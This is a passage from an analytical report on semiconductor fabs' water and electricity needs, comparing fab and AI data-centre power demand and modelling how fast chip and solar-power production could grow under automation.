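The second stage could be late for the last fabs. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Environment Begins Basic and Detailed Design* gives 2035 as the original date for the stage's 762,000 tonnes of water a day, two years after SK hynix plans to complete its fourth fab.

SK hynix also has a separate supply, a 36.9 km pipeline from the Namhan River designed to bring 265,000 tonnes a day. The city of Yeoju, which controlled a permit for the pipeline, objected to it and delayed the whole project, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Secures Water Supply for Yongin Cluster... Construction Gains Momentum*. This is clearer evidence of water supply delaying a fab than any of the evidence about electricity at Yongin, although the delay came from a permit dispute rather than a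 shortage of water in the river.

Samsung's older fabs at Giheung and Hwaseong will replace 120,000 tonnes a day of Paldang water with treated wastewater, and the water they give up will help supply the new site in Yongin, The Asia Business Daily reports. Construction is already straining the supply to nearby homes. A local reservoir designed to supply 13,200 cubic metres a day has been supplying 25,550, and city officials have asked SK hynix to use less water for building work (The Asia Business Daily's *Yongin City Mobilizes to Resolve Baegam and Wonsam Water Supply Issues*).

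### Turning electricity into fresh water

Desalination makes it possible to express a water shortage as an amount of energy. To push fresh water out of seawater, a reverse osmosis plant needs a pressure of about 60 bar. For each cubic metre of fresh water, that takes at least:

$$60 \text{ bar} \times 1 \text{ m}^3 = 6 \text{ MJ} \approx 1.7 \text{ kWh}$$

Pumps waste some energy, and so do the devices that recover pressure from the leftover brine. The plant also has to draw in the seawater, filter it and deliver the product. Modern plants typically use 3 to 4 kWh per cubic metre in total. At 3.5 kWh, replacing all of TSMC's tap water worldwide would take:

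$$127.1 \text{ million m}^3 \times 3.5 \text{ kWh/m}^3 \approx 445 \text{ GWh}$$

This is 1.5% of the 28.77 TWh of electricity TSMC used in 2025, or between 1.3% and 1.8% across the whole range. It averages about 51 MW, and is half the electricity that TSMC's 2025 energy-saving measures save each year. Reclaiming wastewater generally takes even less energy, because wastewater contains much less salt than seawater. A country with enough power to run its fabs therefore also has enough to produce their water.

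TSMC could also afford to replace all its tap water in Taiwan with desalinated water. Taiwan's planned desalination plant at Chiayi will cost NT$28.7 billion and produce 100,000 cubic metres a day, according to 張 (2026), in *搶救南科嘉義用水！首座大型海淡BOT案過關 2032年起日供用水10萬噸*. The construction cost is about NT$31 per cubic metre when spread over the 25 years that a private company will run the plant. Electricity adds NT$15, at the NT$4.3 per kWh that TSMC's energy savings imply. At this price, replacing all the tap water would cost TSMC about NT$5 billion a year, or 0.3% of its 2025 net income. Even if interest and maintenance doubled the cost, it would stay well below 1% of net income. TSMC already spent NT$14.3 billion on saving and reclaiming water in 2025. It also signed contracts that year for another 136,000 cubic metres a day of desalinated water, equal to 45% of its current tap water use in Taiwan.

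### Construction time, brine and competing users

Money can buy more water, but it takes years. Taiwan's National Development Council approved the draft plan for the Chiayi plant in November 2026, but the cabinet still has to approve it, and the first water should arrive only in 2032. A chipmaker could finish a fab in half that time. Before the Chiayi plant can supply water, one ministry has to reclaim land from the sea for the site, the water company has to lay pipes, and a private operator has to build the plant.

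Wastewater plants can also be slow. One in Cheongju, South Korea, took 42 months from the start of the project to the start of construction, including 15 months for a feasibility study. Korean businesses want the government to limit the time before construction to 18 months for such projects (권 (2026), in *한경협 "반도체 팹은 속도전인데 도로·용수 더디다"…41건 개선 건의*). Large new water works in South Korea take more than ten years to build, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *South Korea acts over water supply*.

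Delays in getting reclaimed water can also hold up a fab that has enough tap water. TSMC makes commitments during environmental reviews of its new fabs, and it warns that such delays could hinder advanced production.

Desalination can also harm the local environment. A typical plant turns a little less than half of its seawater into fresh water and returns the rest to the sea nearly twice as salty. The Chiayi plant would discharge around 120,000 cubic metres of this brine a day along a coast with many oyster farms. Mixing the brine well with seawater can limit the harm, but resolving objections from fishing communities could take longer than the engineering. The council's head has told the project's managers to consult fishing and farming groups before and during construction.

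When a government relies on dams instead, drought remains a risk and other users have to give up water. South Korea plans to supply the four Honam fabs with 650,000 tonnes a day, more than the city of Gwangju uses. *Drought risk missing in water supply plan for new chip cluster* (Nam, 2026) lists the sources: 300,000 tonnes from enlarging the Dongbok Dam, 150,000 from surpluses at two other dams, 100,000 from hydropower and 100,000 from farming. The ministry says it could find another 410,000 tonnes a day in an emergency. In August the government also decided to build five new dams across the country, partly to supply chip plants (Money Today, *Five new dams to be built in Yeoncheon and other areas*, 2026).

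Gwangju came close to rationing water in the drought of 2022 and 2023. A national plan from before the Honam project estimates that the region would be short 78 million tonnes of water a year in a once-in-50-years drought. The fabs would use 650,000 tonnes a day, or 237 million a year. The government has not said whose water would be cut first. Samsung and SK hynix will want a guaranteed supply, because an interrupted rinse can ruin wafers. Any such guarantee will leave farmers and households with more of the shortage.

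## Do fabs and data centres run into the same energy limit?

Fabs and data centres mostly don't run into the same energy limit. Making the chips for one gigawatt of AI servers takes about 35 to 60 MW of fab power for a year, and the servers then draw nearly a gigawatt for as long as they run. Most advanced fabs are in East Asia and most AI data centres are in the United States, so the two rarely compete for the same electricity. Data centres have been short of both grid connections and chips since 2025. Companies and analysts disagree about which shortage matters more, but they do not blame the chip shortage on a lack of power for fabs.

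### The two loads worldwide

There seems to be no published total for the electricity that all the world's fabs use. The closest figure is from Semenova, who found that 28 chipmakers used 131 TWh of energy in 2023. Those companies hold 68% of capacity, so the total would be 193 TWh if the rest used as much energy per unit of capacity. The sample's energy use grew by about 11% a year from 2015 to 2023, and two more years at that pace would put the world total at 160 to 240 TWh in 2025. TSMC's electricity use rose by 20% over those two years, so the pace is reasonable. The top of the range is probably too high, because smaller chipmakers tend to run older processes that use less electricity per wafer.

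Data centres have better electricity statistics than fabs. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and demand, bases its data centre estimates on server shipments. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025 and projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030. AI-focused data centres, which hold large numbers of accelerators, are projected to use 465 TWh in 2030, slightly more than triple their 2025 use.

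| Load | Year | TWh | Average GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chipmakers (rough estimate) | 2025 | 160–240 | 18–27 |
| Making Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators | 2024 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All data centres | 2025 | 485 | 55 |
| AI-focused data centres | 2025 | about 150 | 17 |
| All data centres | 2030 | 950 | 108 |
| AI-focused data centres | 2030 | 465 | 53 |

In 2025, AI-focused data centres used about as much electricity as the whole chip industry, which also makes chips for phones, cars and washing machines. Their electricity use is growing much faster than the chip industry's, and rose 50% in 2025. Another 50% rise would bring it to about 26 GW in 2026, which fits Ostrovsky's estimate of "tens of gigawatts" for AI computing in mid-2026.

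The forecasts for 2030 are further apart. Ostrovsky, writing for Epoch AI, calculates that American AI data centres alone could demand 100 GW by then if the current trend continues. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres worldwide to use about 50 GW on average. Part of the gap arises because Ostrovsky's figure is for peak demand and the IEA's is for average use, but the IEA also assumes that shortages of chips and electrical equipment will slow construction.

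One forecast of fabs' electricity use looks too low. Tom's Hardware's *Each EUV chipmaking tool consumes as much power as a small city* reports a TechInsights estimate that all the fabs with EUV machines will use 54 TWh a year by 2030 (the article misprints this as 54,000 gigawatts). Taipower expects Taiwan's chip industry alone to use 80 TWh that year, although its figure includes packaging and server assembly. TechInsights seems to have assumed that the EUV machines, which would use about 6.1 TWh, take 11% of a fab's electricity. Based on the estimate of 5.5 kWh per exposure, their share would be closer to 5% for a wafer with 20 EUV exposures, which would put the fabs' total at about 120 TWh.

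### Power to make the chips, power to run them

To compare the loads of fabs and data centres fairly, we need to know how many wafers go into a gigawatt of servers. Dylan Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centres. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from around March 2026, he estimates that a gigawatt of servers using Rubin, Nvidia's successor to the Blackwell generation, takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 for memory.

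A processor wafer takes 2,000 kWh in imec's model fab and 2,800 kWh at TSMC's 2025 average. For memory wafers the only figure is Greenpeace's assumption of 1,036 kWh, so 2,000 kWh, as much as a processor wafer in imec's model, is a cautious upper limit. The low and high estimates are:

$$61{,}000 \times 2{,}000 + 170{,}000 \times 1{,}036 \approx 300 \text{ GWh}$$

$$61{,}000 \times 2{,}800 + 170{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \approx 510 \text{ GWh}$$

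That averages 34 to 58 MW over a year. Patel's gigawatt counts only the computing equipment, and he adds 20 to 30% for cooling and electrical losses. If the servers average 70% of their peak power, as in the estimate for GPUs serving users, the data centre draws 0.84 to 0.91 GW. This is 15 to 27 times the average power used to make the chips, and the data centre will need it every year.

Older accelerators give an even wider gap. Making an H100 took about 201 kWh of fab electricity, and running one takes 1,275 watts of server power, so making a gigawatt of them took an average of 18 MW for a year. Total electricity use provides another check. Alex de Vries-Gao, who also did Greenpeace's calculation, estimated that AI hardware would use 46 to 82 TWh in 2025, or an average of 5.3 to 9.4 GW, according to w.media's *Measuring AI’s power appetite ‘bottom-up’*. Katrin W. and colleagues estimate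 that making the accelerators of 2023 and 2024 took 1.2 TWh of electricity in total. If those accelerators account for most of the hardware de Vries-Gao counted, making the hardware for each gigawatt of load took an average of 15 to 26 MW of fab power for a year.

| Accelerators | Fab power for one year, per GW of load |
|---|---|
| H100 | 18 MW |
| Nvidia and AMD models made in 2023 and 2024 | 15–26 MW |
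| Rubin | 34–58 MW |

Fab power per gigawatt seems to have doubled or tripled in three years, mainly because newer servers contain much more memory. These figures exclude materials, circuit boards and most of the host server. For an H100, including them brought the embodied energy to three to six times the fab electricity, though suppliers use much of the extra energy at other sites.

Nobody outside the industry knows exactly how many accelerators it makes, and estimates of Nvidia's 2023 shipments differ by a factor of three. This uncertainty affects the total power estimate much more than the ratio of manufacturing power to operating power, because tripling the number of accelerators would roughly triple both.

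Memory supply limits the total fab power needed to make AI chips. The IEA cites analysts who think memory makers can supply enough for at most 25 GW of AI servers a year until 2027. Making enough Rubin chips to fill those servers would take 0.9 to 1.5 GW of fab power, or 7 to 13 TWh a year. That would be between 3 and 8% of the electricity chipmakers used in 2025.

Data-centre power demand also accumulates as more chips are installed, while fab demand depends on how many are made each year. If the industry adds 20 GW of accelerators every year, the rate the IEA expects by 2030, making them takes a steady 0.7 to 1.2 GW. Running them adds nearly 20 GW of load each year until owners start to retire old machines, so after five years data centres would need about 90 GW more than at the start.

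### Different grids and different remedies

Fabs can still run short of power despite a ratio of 15 or more to one, because their smaller load is concentrated in a few places. The 2024 accelerators that Greenpeace studied all came from fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. According to Patel, more than 70% of AI data centres are in the United States. A full substation in Virginia therefore has no effect on TSMC, nor do Taiwan's thin evening reserves prevent accelerators from running in Texas.

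A power shortage at a fab would reduce AI computing far more than an equal shortage at a data centre. Making the processor wafers for a gigawatt of Rubin servers takes only 14 to 20 MW for a year. If TSMC were 100 MW short and made fewer of these wafers, the world would have 5 to 7 GW fewer accelerators that year. But TSMC would probably cut its least profitable products first, and a government that wanted to protect the industry could find 100 MW more easily than 5 GW.

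The two kinds of site also need different things from the grid. Fabs need a constant load with a very steady voltage, while power demand at AI data centres can be erratic. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes repeated swings of more than half a site's rated capacity within a second, which operators smooth out with batteries. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of battery storage by 2030. Data centre operators willing to pause some work at peak times may get connected sooner.

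Data centres can be built where power is available, or generate their own. The IEA expects them to have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation by 2030, mostly in the United States. Patel expects about half of new data-centre capacity to have its own generation by the end of the decade, with equipment ranging from ship engines to fuel cells, and counts 16 manufacturers of gas-powered equipment. The IEA is more cautious, noting that only about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects have started clearing land or building, that new gas turbines can take around five years to arrive, and that a site without a grid connection needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its load. Patel's forecast may be too optimistic about dates, because satellite images of construction sites are better evidence than order books.

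Fabs have made much less use of on-site power, and the main examples, Terafab and Yongin's gas plants, are still plans.

An energy crisis can also affect fabs without cutting their electricity. Chipmakers use helium to cool equipment and have no good substitute. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants in 2026. Taiwan and South Korea had been buying more than half of their helium from the Gulf. The IEA reports that chipmakers kept producing by drawing on stocks and other suppliers.

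Where fabs and data centres share a grid in East Asia, fabs seem to get priority. Taiwan's economy minister has warned of possible restrictions on new data centres near Taipei but not on fabs, and South Korea's KEPCO has brought forward power lines specifically for chipmakers. Neither country's utility appears to have published a formal order of priority, so this is an inference from how governments have acted.

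Fabs have less protection in Texas. During the 2021 winter storm, Austin's utility told Samsung's fab to shut down. New fabs there must also compete with many other applications for large grid connections, about three-quarters of which came from data centres at the end of 2024. The IEA reports that these applications grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, compared with the state's record demand of 85 GW. Many of the projects will never be built, but the grid operator still has to study them.

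### What each can pay

Electricity is a small part of the cost of running both fabs and data centres. TSMC used 28.77 TWh of electricity in 2025, which would have cost roughly NT$124 billion if it had paid the Taiwanese price of about NT$4.3 per kWh everywhere. That is 3% of its revenue and 8% of its cost of production. For data centres, Patel puts the full cost of an H100 at $1.40 an hour over five years and estimates that doubling the price of power would add about $0.10, so electricity is around 7% of the cost.

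However, TSMC takes in more revenue per kilowatt-hour than a data centre renting out H100s. Its 2025 revenue was $122.4 billion, or $4.26 per kWh. An H100 that rents for $2 an hour and draws 1.05 to 1.5 kW brings in $1.33 to $1.90 per kWh.

| US dollars per kWh | TSMC, 2025 | H100 rented at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Price of electricity | 0.14 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Revenue | 4.26 | 1.33–1.90 |
| Profit | 1.92 | 0.40–0.57 |

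TSMC's profit figure is after tax and research spending, while the H100's is before the operator's other overheads, so a like-for-like comparison would widen TSMC's lead. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI capacity rents for roughly $10 billion a year, which gives a similar revenue for data centres, $1.14 per kWh. If fabs and data centres ever had to bid for the same power, TSMC could pay several times today's price and outbid a company that rents out accelerators. An AI company that earns far more from its models than it pays in rent could bid higher.

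Data-centre owners can still afford very expensive electricity. Patel thinks they would accept generating equipment at $3,500 per kilowatt, more than twice the cost of an efficient gas plant. At that price, and with the IEA's figure of 30 to 70% extra capacity, a gigawatt would cost $4.6 to $6.0 billion. The data centre and its chips cost about $50 billion, so the added expense doesn't change whether the project is worth building.

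TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, kept building fabs there and used more electricity each year even though its electricity tariff nearly doubled. Taipower raised the tariff four times between July 2022 and October 2024, by about 15%, 17%, 25% and 14%. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 56.1% in 2024 to 59.9% in 2025. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) gives a margin of 66.4% for the third quarter of 2026. If the 2025 electricity price had doubled again, that year's margin would have fallen by about three percentage points, roughly to its 2024 level.

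This is strong evidence that electricity prices do not limit TSMC, but TSMC has almost no competition for its best chips and can pass its costs on. A company that makes cheap chips on an old production line earns far less per kilowatt-hour. If electricity prices ever forced fabs to close, those fabs would probably close first, with little effect on the supply of AI accelerators.

### Chips or power first?

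In 2025 the case that power was limiting data centres looked strong. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published that year, estimates that a very large data centre takes one to three years to build, and that some take longer. Meta's Hyperion site, with more than 1.5 GW, had a lead time of four to five years. At the end of October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that Microsoft had chips it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings close to a power supply. He said chip supply was not the problem.

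Nadella's statement is good evidence because he was admitting a weakness in his own company. It also describes a limit on delivering power, since Microsoft lacked sites with power rather than energy in general. Other quotations from technology executives are weaker evidence. MacroMicro's *The AI Power Endgame* concludes from three of them that the bottleneck has moved from computing to power, but two of the three don't describe accelerators sitting unused for lack of power. In one, Sam Altman of OpenAI says that AI needs breakthroughs in energy technology to reach its next stage, and in the other, Nvidia's Jensen Huang says that cheap energy will help China.

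TSMC's customers gave a different account a few months after Nadella. On 15 January, in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he had asked cloud companies about power for their data centres. One told him that it had started working on its power supply five or six years earlier, and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". Wei said TSMC had also checked the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems and found no problem so far.

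Customers who want more wafers have an incentive to tell TSMC this. TSMC did back its view by planning to invest $52 to $56 billion in 2026, though Wei admitted to being "very nervous" that the demand might not be real. By October it expected to spend $60 to $64 billion. 박 reports that TSMC had by then sent a team to the United States to inspect power supplies and data-centre construction. It still found more demand than it could meet and expected supply to be tighter in 2027. TSMC had an interest in sounding confident, because it was answering investors' doubts in a week when chip shares had fallen sharply. But sending its own inspectors is a better check than asking customers.

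Patel argues most firmly that the limit is moving back to chips because they take longer to supply, though he accepts that power and data centres were a major bottleneck. Builders can finish a data centre in less than a year (Amazon has done it in eight months), whereas a fab takes two or three years. By 2028 or 2029, he expects the limit to be ASML's output of EUV machines, currently about 70 a year. The comparison is a little unfair, since the eight months are for the building, and the IEA finds that a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. His argument depends on companies being able to avoid that wait by using their own generators.

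He also points out that renters have paid as much as $2.40 an hour for H100s, well above the $1.40 they cost to run. That shows a shortage of working accelerators, but the shortage could be of chips or of powered buildings to put them in, because the rent covers both. Patel himself mentions delays at data centres belonging to Oracle, CoreWeave, Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

Memory prices are a cleaner test because they do not include a building or a grid connection. According to the IEA, memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. If power had been the only limit, buyers would have had little reason to compete so hard for memory. The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least late 2027. It also lists grid connections, transformers and turbines as problems, as well as chips.

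In July 2026 Ostrovsky took a position between the two, expecting that AI companies could probably buy their way round slow grid connections.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different companies at different times. Microsoft could have more chips than powered buildings in October 2025 while another cloud company, which had planned its power years earlier, wanted more wafers in January. The evidence for 2026 suggests that chips are the tighter limit across the industry, though grid connections remain the tighter limit at many individual sites.

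Explanations for the chip shortage mostly concern construction and equipment. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) quotes Wei in April as saying that a fab takes two to three years to build and another two to three to reach full production. In October, TSMC said the supply of chipmaking equipment was still tight and that its capacity had historically grown by only about 5 to 9% a year. The IEA blames the memory shortage on the two years it takes to open a new fab and on high-bandwidth memory, which needs three times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Patel points to cleanrooms and tools.

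Wei came closest to naming electricity as a limit. When an analyst asked in January about power for data centres, he replied, "I worry about the electricity in Taiwan first", and added that he needed enough of it to expand without limits. He was talking about fabs TSMC had yet to build, and he did not say that a power shortage had already reduced its wafer output.

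## Would fabs become power-limited if computing capacity grew much faster?

Fabs could run short of energy only if computing capacity grew extremely fast. If accelerators' total power draw grew 2.5-fold a year, making the chips would take about 3% as much power as running them. If power draw doubled every month, making the chips would take about 70% as much power as running them, or several times as much including the energy used to build the fabs. At that pace, fabs and data centres would share a limit on total energy, but it is doubtful that anyone could build fabs that quickly.

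### Factories that build factories

The case for much faster growth depends on automating labour. Today, a new factory is of little use without workers to run it, so most output goes to consumption. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) models an economy in which AI and robots can do all the work and most output goes into building more factories. Using US government tables of what each industry buys from every other, he calculates that this economy could double about once a year, or closer to once every two years without fossil fuels.

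Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* assumes that factories keep using the production methods of 2017. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lets them drop offices, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to older methods that need more labour but less equipment. This shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also considers it possible for the number of robots to double within months, and points out that duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in under 48 hours. Duckweed is weak evidence about factories, because it doesn't have to generate or transmit electricity.

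Space engineers have already studied self-replicating factories. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) models a lunar industry in which each set of equipment makes up to two new sets a year. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) counts a factory as doubled when its mass, energy production and machine production have all doubled. If that took less than a year, a small factory could grow into a large colony within two decades. But this factory makes only "almost all" of its own parts, and it would probably have to import chips, since a fab needs hundreds of specialised machines.

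The main objection on Earth also concerns chips. An engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States argues in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* that even with capable robots and AI ten times as fast as human office workers, advanced chip capacity would grow only about 17 or 18% a year over the next two to three years, up from 14%. Assembling and setting up an EUV machine takes seven to nine months. Engineers then spend one or two years raising the yield of a new process, and they can't do this by simulation alone because a change at one step may cause defects hundreds of steps later. Robots would add little because fabs already run automatically apart from maintenance and repairs.

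Readers of Part 1 raised the same problem. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that building more capacity can make up for long lead times. But the tables he uses may hide the difficulty because they don't separate the most advanced chips from simpler ones. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* concedes that chips and robots could be harder to scale up than energy.

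The two forecasts are partly about different periods. The Samsung engineer's forecast covers a few years starting from today's suppliers, and he calls the 20 to 30% speed-up a guess. Binder calculates the fastest growth possible once the whole economy has reorganised to grow. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* supports caution about the early years, because robot production now doubles about every three years and can't rise much above that trend until new factories open.

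### Making power and running power

A short formula shows how growth affects the power needed to make chips. Suppose the accelerators in service draw *N* gigawatts, and this load grows at a continuous rate *g*, so after *t* years it is *e*^(*gt*) times as large. If the load grows 2.5-fold a year, *g* is ln 2.5, or 0.92 a year. Owners also scrap old chips, at a rate of *d* times the load a year. Chipmakers therefore have to supply chips that draw *gN* gigawatts a year for growth and *dN* for replacements.

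If a chip's energy payback time is *T* years, making one gigawatt of new load takes *T* gigawatt-years of energy, and the power needed to make chips is *T*(*g* + *d*)*N*. Dividing by the running load gives:

$$\frac{\text{power for making chips}}{\text{power for running them}} = T(g+d)$$

With a payback time of 10 days (0.027 years), load growing 2.5-fold a year and a fifth of it retiring annually:

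$$0.027 \times (0.92 + 0.2) \approx 0.03$$

For load that doubles every month, *g* is 12 × ln 2, or 8.3 a year. With a payback time of 30 days:

$$0.082 \times (8.3 + 0.2) \approx 0.70$$

Much of the increase comes from assuming a longer payback time. The table separates the two effects, with *d* at 0.2 throughout.

| Growth of the load | *T* = 10 days | *T* = 30 days | *T* = 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
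| 50% a year | 2% | 5% | 17% |
| 2.5-fold a year | 3% | 9% | 31% |
| Doubling every four months | 6% | 19% | 62% |
| Doubling every month | 23% | 70% | 233% |

Ten days is a reasonable estimate for the fab electricity in an H100's chips, and 30 days for the whole accelerator with its share of the server. For the newer Rubin generation, fab electricity alone comes to 14 to 24 days. The 50% row matches the growth in AI data centres' electricity use in 2025. Fabs would still use far less power than the chips they make even if computing capacity doubled every four months, the fastest growth Binder thinks existing methods allow.

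The formula uses the growth of the electrical load, which is slower than the growth of computing capacity if chips become more efficient. For example, if capacity grew 2.5-fold a year while the electricity used per calculation fell by 30% a year, the load would grow by only 75% a year. With *T* at 10 days, the ratio would fall from 3% to 2%. But a chip that takes the same energy to make and draws half as much power has twice the payback time, which pushes the ratio back up.

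### Three months in the fab

So far the calculation assumes that chips start work as soon as the fab has spent the energy to make them. In fact, an advanced wafer spends about 90 days in production, by the figure Binder uses. Fabs are therefore always making chips for a future load that is larger than today's. If they spent all the energy at the start of a lead time *L*, the ratio would be:

$$T(g+d)\,e^{gL}$$

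This is an upper limit, because fabs spend the energy throughout production. If they spend it evenly, the factor is (*e*^(*gL*) − 1)/*gL* instead.

| Lead time | 2.5-fold a year, *T* = 10 days | Doubling every month, *T* = 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 70% |
| 30 days, energy spread evenly | 3.2% | 100% |
| 90 days, energy spread evenly | 3.4% | 230% |
| 90 days, all energy at the start | 3.8% | 545% |

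If the load grows 2.5-fold a year, it rises only 25% during the 90 days a wafer spends in the fab, so the delay hardly matters, but if the load doubles every month, it grows nearly eightfold in that time. Binder assumes that advanced AI could cut most production times to a third, which would shorten the wafer's time in the fab to 30 days. Even then, making the chips would take as much power as running them.

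Long lead times also limit how fast an industry can grow at all. Part 3 illustrates this with a single kind of equipment that makes more of itself. If each unit produces *a* new units a year, and each new unit takes *L* years to enter service, the growth rate satisfies:

$$g = a\,e^{-gL}$$

When *L* is short compared with the doubling time, *g* is close to *a*. When *L* is long, making the equipment more productive raises *g* very little. For capacity to double every month with a 90-day delay, *a* would have to be about 65, so every machine would have to produce a copy of itself every five or six days.

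Building a fab takes much longer than making a wafer. At monthly doubling, an industry whose fabs took two years to build would have to start construction on about 17 million times its current capacity. Binder expects robot crews working day and night to finish factory buildings in three to six months, which would still mean starting construction on 8 to 64 times the current capacity. The 70% case therefore shows what the formula implies, but it isn't a plausible forecast for anything like today's fabs.

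### The energy in the fabs themselves

Faster growth also makes the energy used to build fabs and their tools more important. A fab spreads that energy across many wafers over a long life, but in a rapidly growing industry most fabs are new and have made few wafers so far.

Part 4 measures this with a breakeven time *B*, which is how long a factory must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it. This energy includes what suppliers used to make the materials. For the American semiconductor sector, *B* comes to about 235 days, or 0.64 years. An industry growing at rate *g* has to keep adding factories at that rate, which multiplies the energy needed to make chips by 1 + *gB*:

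$$\frac{\text{power for making chips and fabs}}{\text{power for running chips}} = T(g+d)(1+gB)$$

At 2.5-fold growth, this raises the ratio from 3% to 5%. At monthly doubling, the ratio rises from 70% to about 445%, even with no lead time. Most of the power would then go into building fabs rather than making chips. Binder also sketches a lighter fab for simpler power-control chips, designed to last only a year, with a breakeven time of 151 days. With that breakeven time, the ratio at monthly doubling would still be more than 300%.

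The 235-day breakeven time may be too short for advanced fabs. It comes from 2017 data on the whole American semiconductor industry and assumes that factories run close to maximum output. TSMC's 2025 emissions suggest a longer time. The machines and buildings it bought accounted for nearly as many emissions as its electricity, materials and fuel supply combined, although the company was growing far more slowly than in either of these cases. Even allowing for that year's burst of construction, this is hard to reconcile with a breakeven time of eight months.

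If emissions are a guide, constructing the data centre building adds about a quarter to the embodied energy of a Google v5p accelerator and its host. Power plants matter far more, because the energy needed to build them can limit the growth of everything else.

### How fast a power supply can copy itself

Even if all the output of existing solar panels went into making new ones, the stock could not grow faster than:

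$$g_{max} = \frac{1}{T_s} - d_s$$

Here *T*s is the panels' energy payback time (how long they take to generate the energy used to make them) and *d*s is the fraction that wears out each year. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) gives a payback time of about one year, depending on the location, and a life of about 20 years. These figures cap growth at 0.95 a year, so a purely solar energy system would take nearly nine months to double, even if all its electricity went into making panels.

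The true cap is probably lower, because published payback times usually count a panel's output as primary energy, which makes the payback look shorter. Part 4 instead estimates a payback of 1.57 years for solar power in an all-electric American economy. At that payback, growth can't exceed 0.64 a year, so doubling takes at least 13 months.

These caps are low compared with the growth rates people discuss for AI. With an energy payback time of one year, a solar supply growing 2.5-fold a year would use about 97% of its output to make new panels. With a payback time of 1.57 years, it could not grow that fast.

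AI can outgrow this cap for a while because the rest of the economy supplies the energy for its power plants. AI-focused data centres use only about 0.5% of the world's roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. But their use would match today's entire supply in less than six years if it grew 2.5-fold a year, and in less than eight months if it doubled every month. Even with automated factories, Binder expects American electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and another two to double again.

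Fossil fuels would allow faster growth than solar power but would emit enormous amounts of carbon. Part 4 puts the maximum growth rate of an automated economy at 1.15 a year with today's energy mix and 0.48 with solar power. If energy were free, the first figure would rise only to about 1.5, because the production of machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

*Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) argues that robots could build an industry on solar power even if each panel returned barely more energy than it took to make. This is correct, but such an industry would grow extremely slowly. If panels lasted 20 years and took 19 to repay the energy used to make them, the stock of panels could grow by only about 0.3% a year.

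### A solar panel designed to last one year

The one-year payback could be shortened, because much of a modern panel's material is there to help it survive decades outdoors, which is wasteful in an economy that doubles every few months. In Part 4, Binder designs a system to last only a year. Its panels are plastic films weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots unroll and staple to the ground. They use perovskites, materials that absorb sunlight in very thin layers. Iron-air batteries store power for the night, and aluminium lines carry electricity 1,000 km.

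Binder calculates that this system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. When the calculation includes the factories that make the system, the supply could double in 13 days, or 16 if those factories take time to build. If the factories took as much energy to build as today's do, doubling would take about a month. Perovskite panels of this kind are not yet in large-scale production, and researchers have tested one of the battery catalysts for only hundreds of hours.

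If such a supply doubled every month, it would spend about a third of its output on its own expansion. In the case where making chips takes 70% as much power as running them, each 100 GW would divide roughly as follows:

| Use | Chips only, GW | Including new fabs, GW |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding the power supply | 33 | 33 |
| Making chips, and fabs where included | 27 | 55 |
| Running chips | 40 | 12 |

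In this economy, fabs would be power-limited in the basic sense that every gigawatt used to make chips would be unavailable for running them or building more power plants.

The estimate for the solar system may be too optimistic because it may understate the energy needed to make the system's chips. The converters need 4 grams of silicon switches per square metre of panel, and Binder assumes that making the switches takes 66 MJ per kilogram. Williams and colleagues' 2002 figure for blank wafers is about 7,700 MJ of electricity per kilogram, before any processing in a fab. If all 4 grams took that much energy, the payback time would rise from about 10 days to 24, and the doubling time from 13 days to between three and six weeks. The 2002 figure probably overstates the energy used today, and some of the 4 grams may be metal or packaging. Still, the energy needed to make chips could strongly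 affect how fast a solar economy grows.

Growth at this speed would also be brief. Covering all the world's land with these panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, compared with 18 terawatts of energy use today. A supply that doubled every month would grow from 18 to 6,000 terawatts in less than nine months. Before then, at around 100 terawatts, the panels would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium. Engineers could extract iodine from seawater and might find a design that needs no caesium.

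### How far could embodied energy fall?

Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning raw materials into a product, whatever the technology. Gutowski and Sekulic (2011) use this kind of analysis in *Thermodynamic Analysis of Resources Used in Manufacturing Processes* to judge how efficiently factories transform materials. Bulk metal production has little room to improve, because the best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the minimum. Decades of engineering have barely changed this (see Part 4).

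Chips are very different. A 300 mm wafer contains about 128 grams of silicon, and we can estimate the minimum energy for each part of the job from standard physical constants:

| What one wafer requires | kWh |
|---|---|
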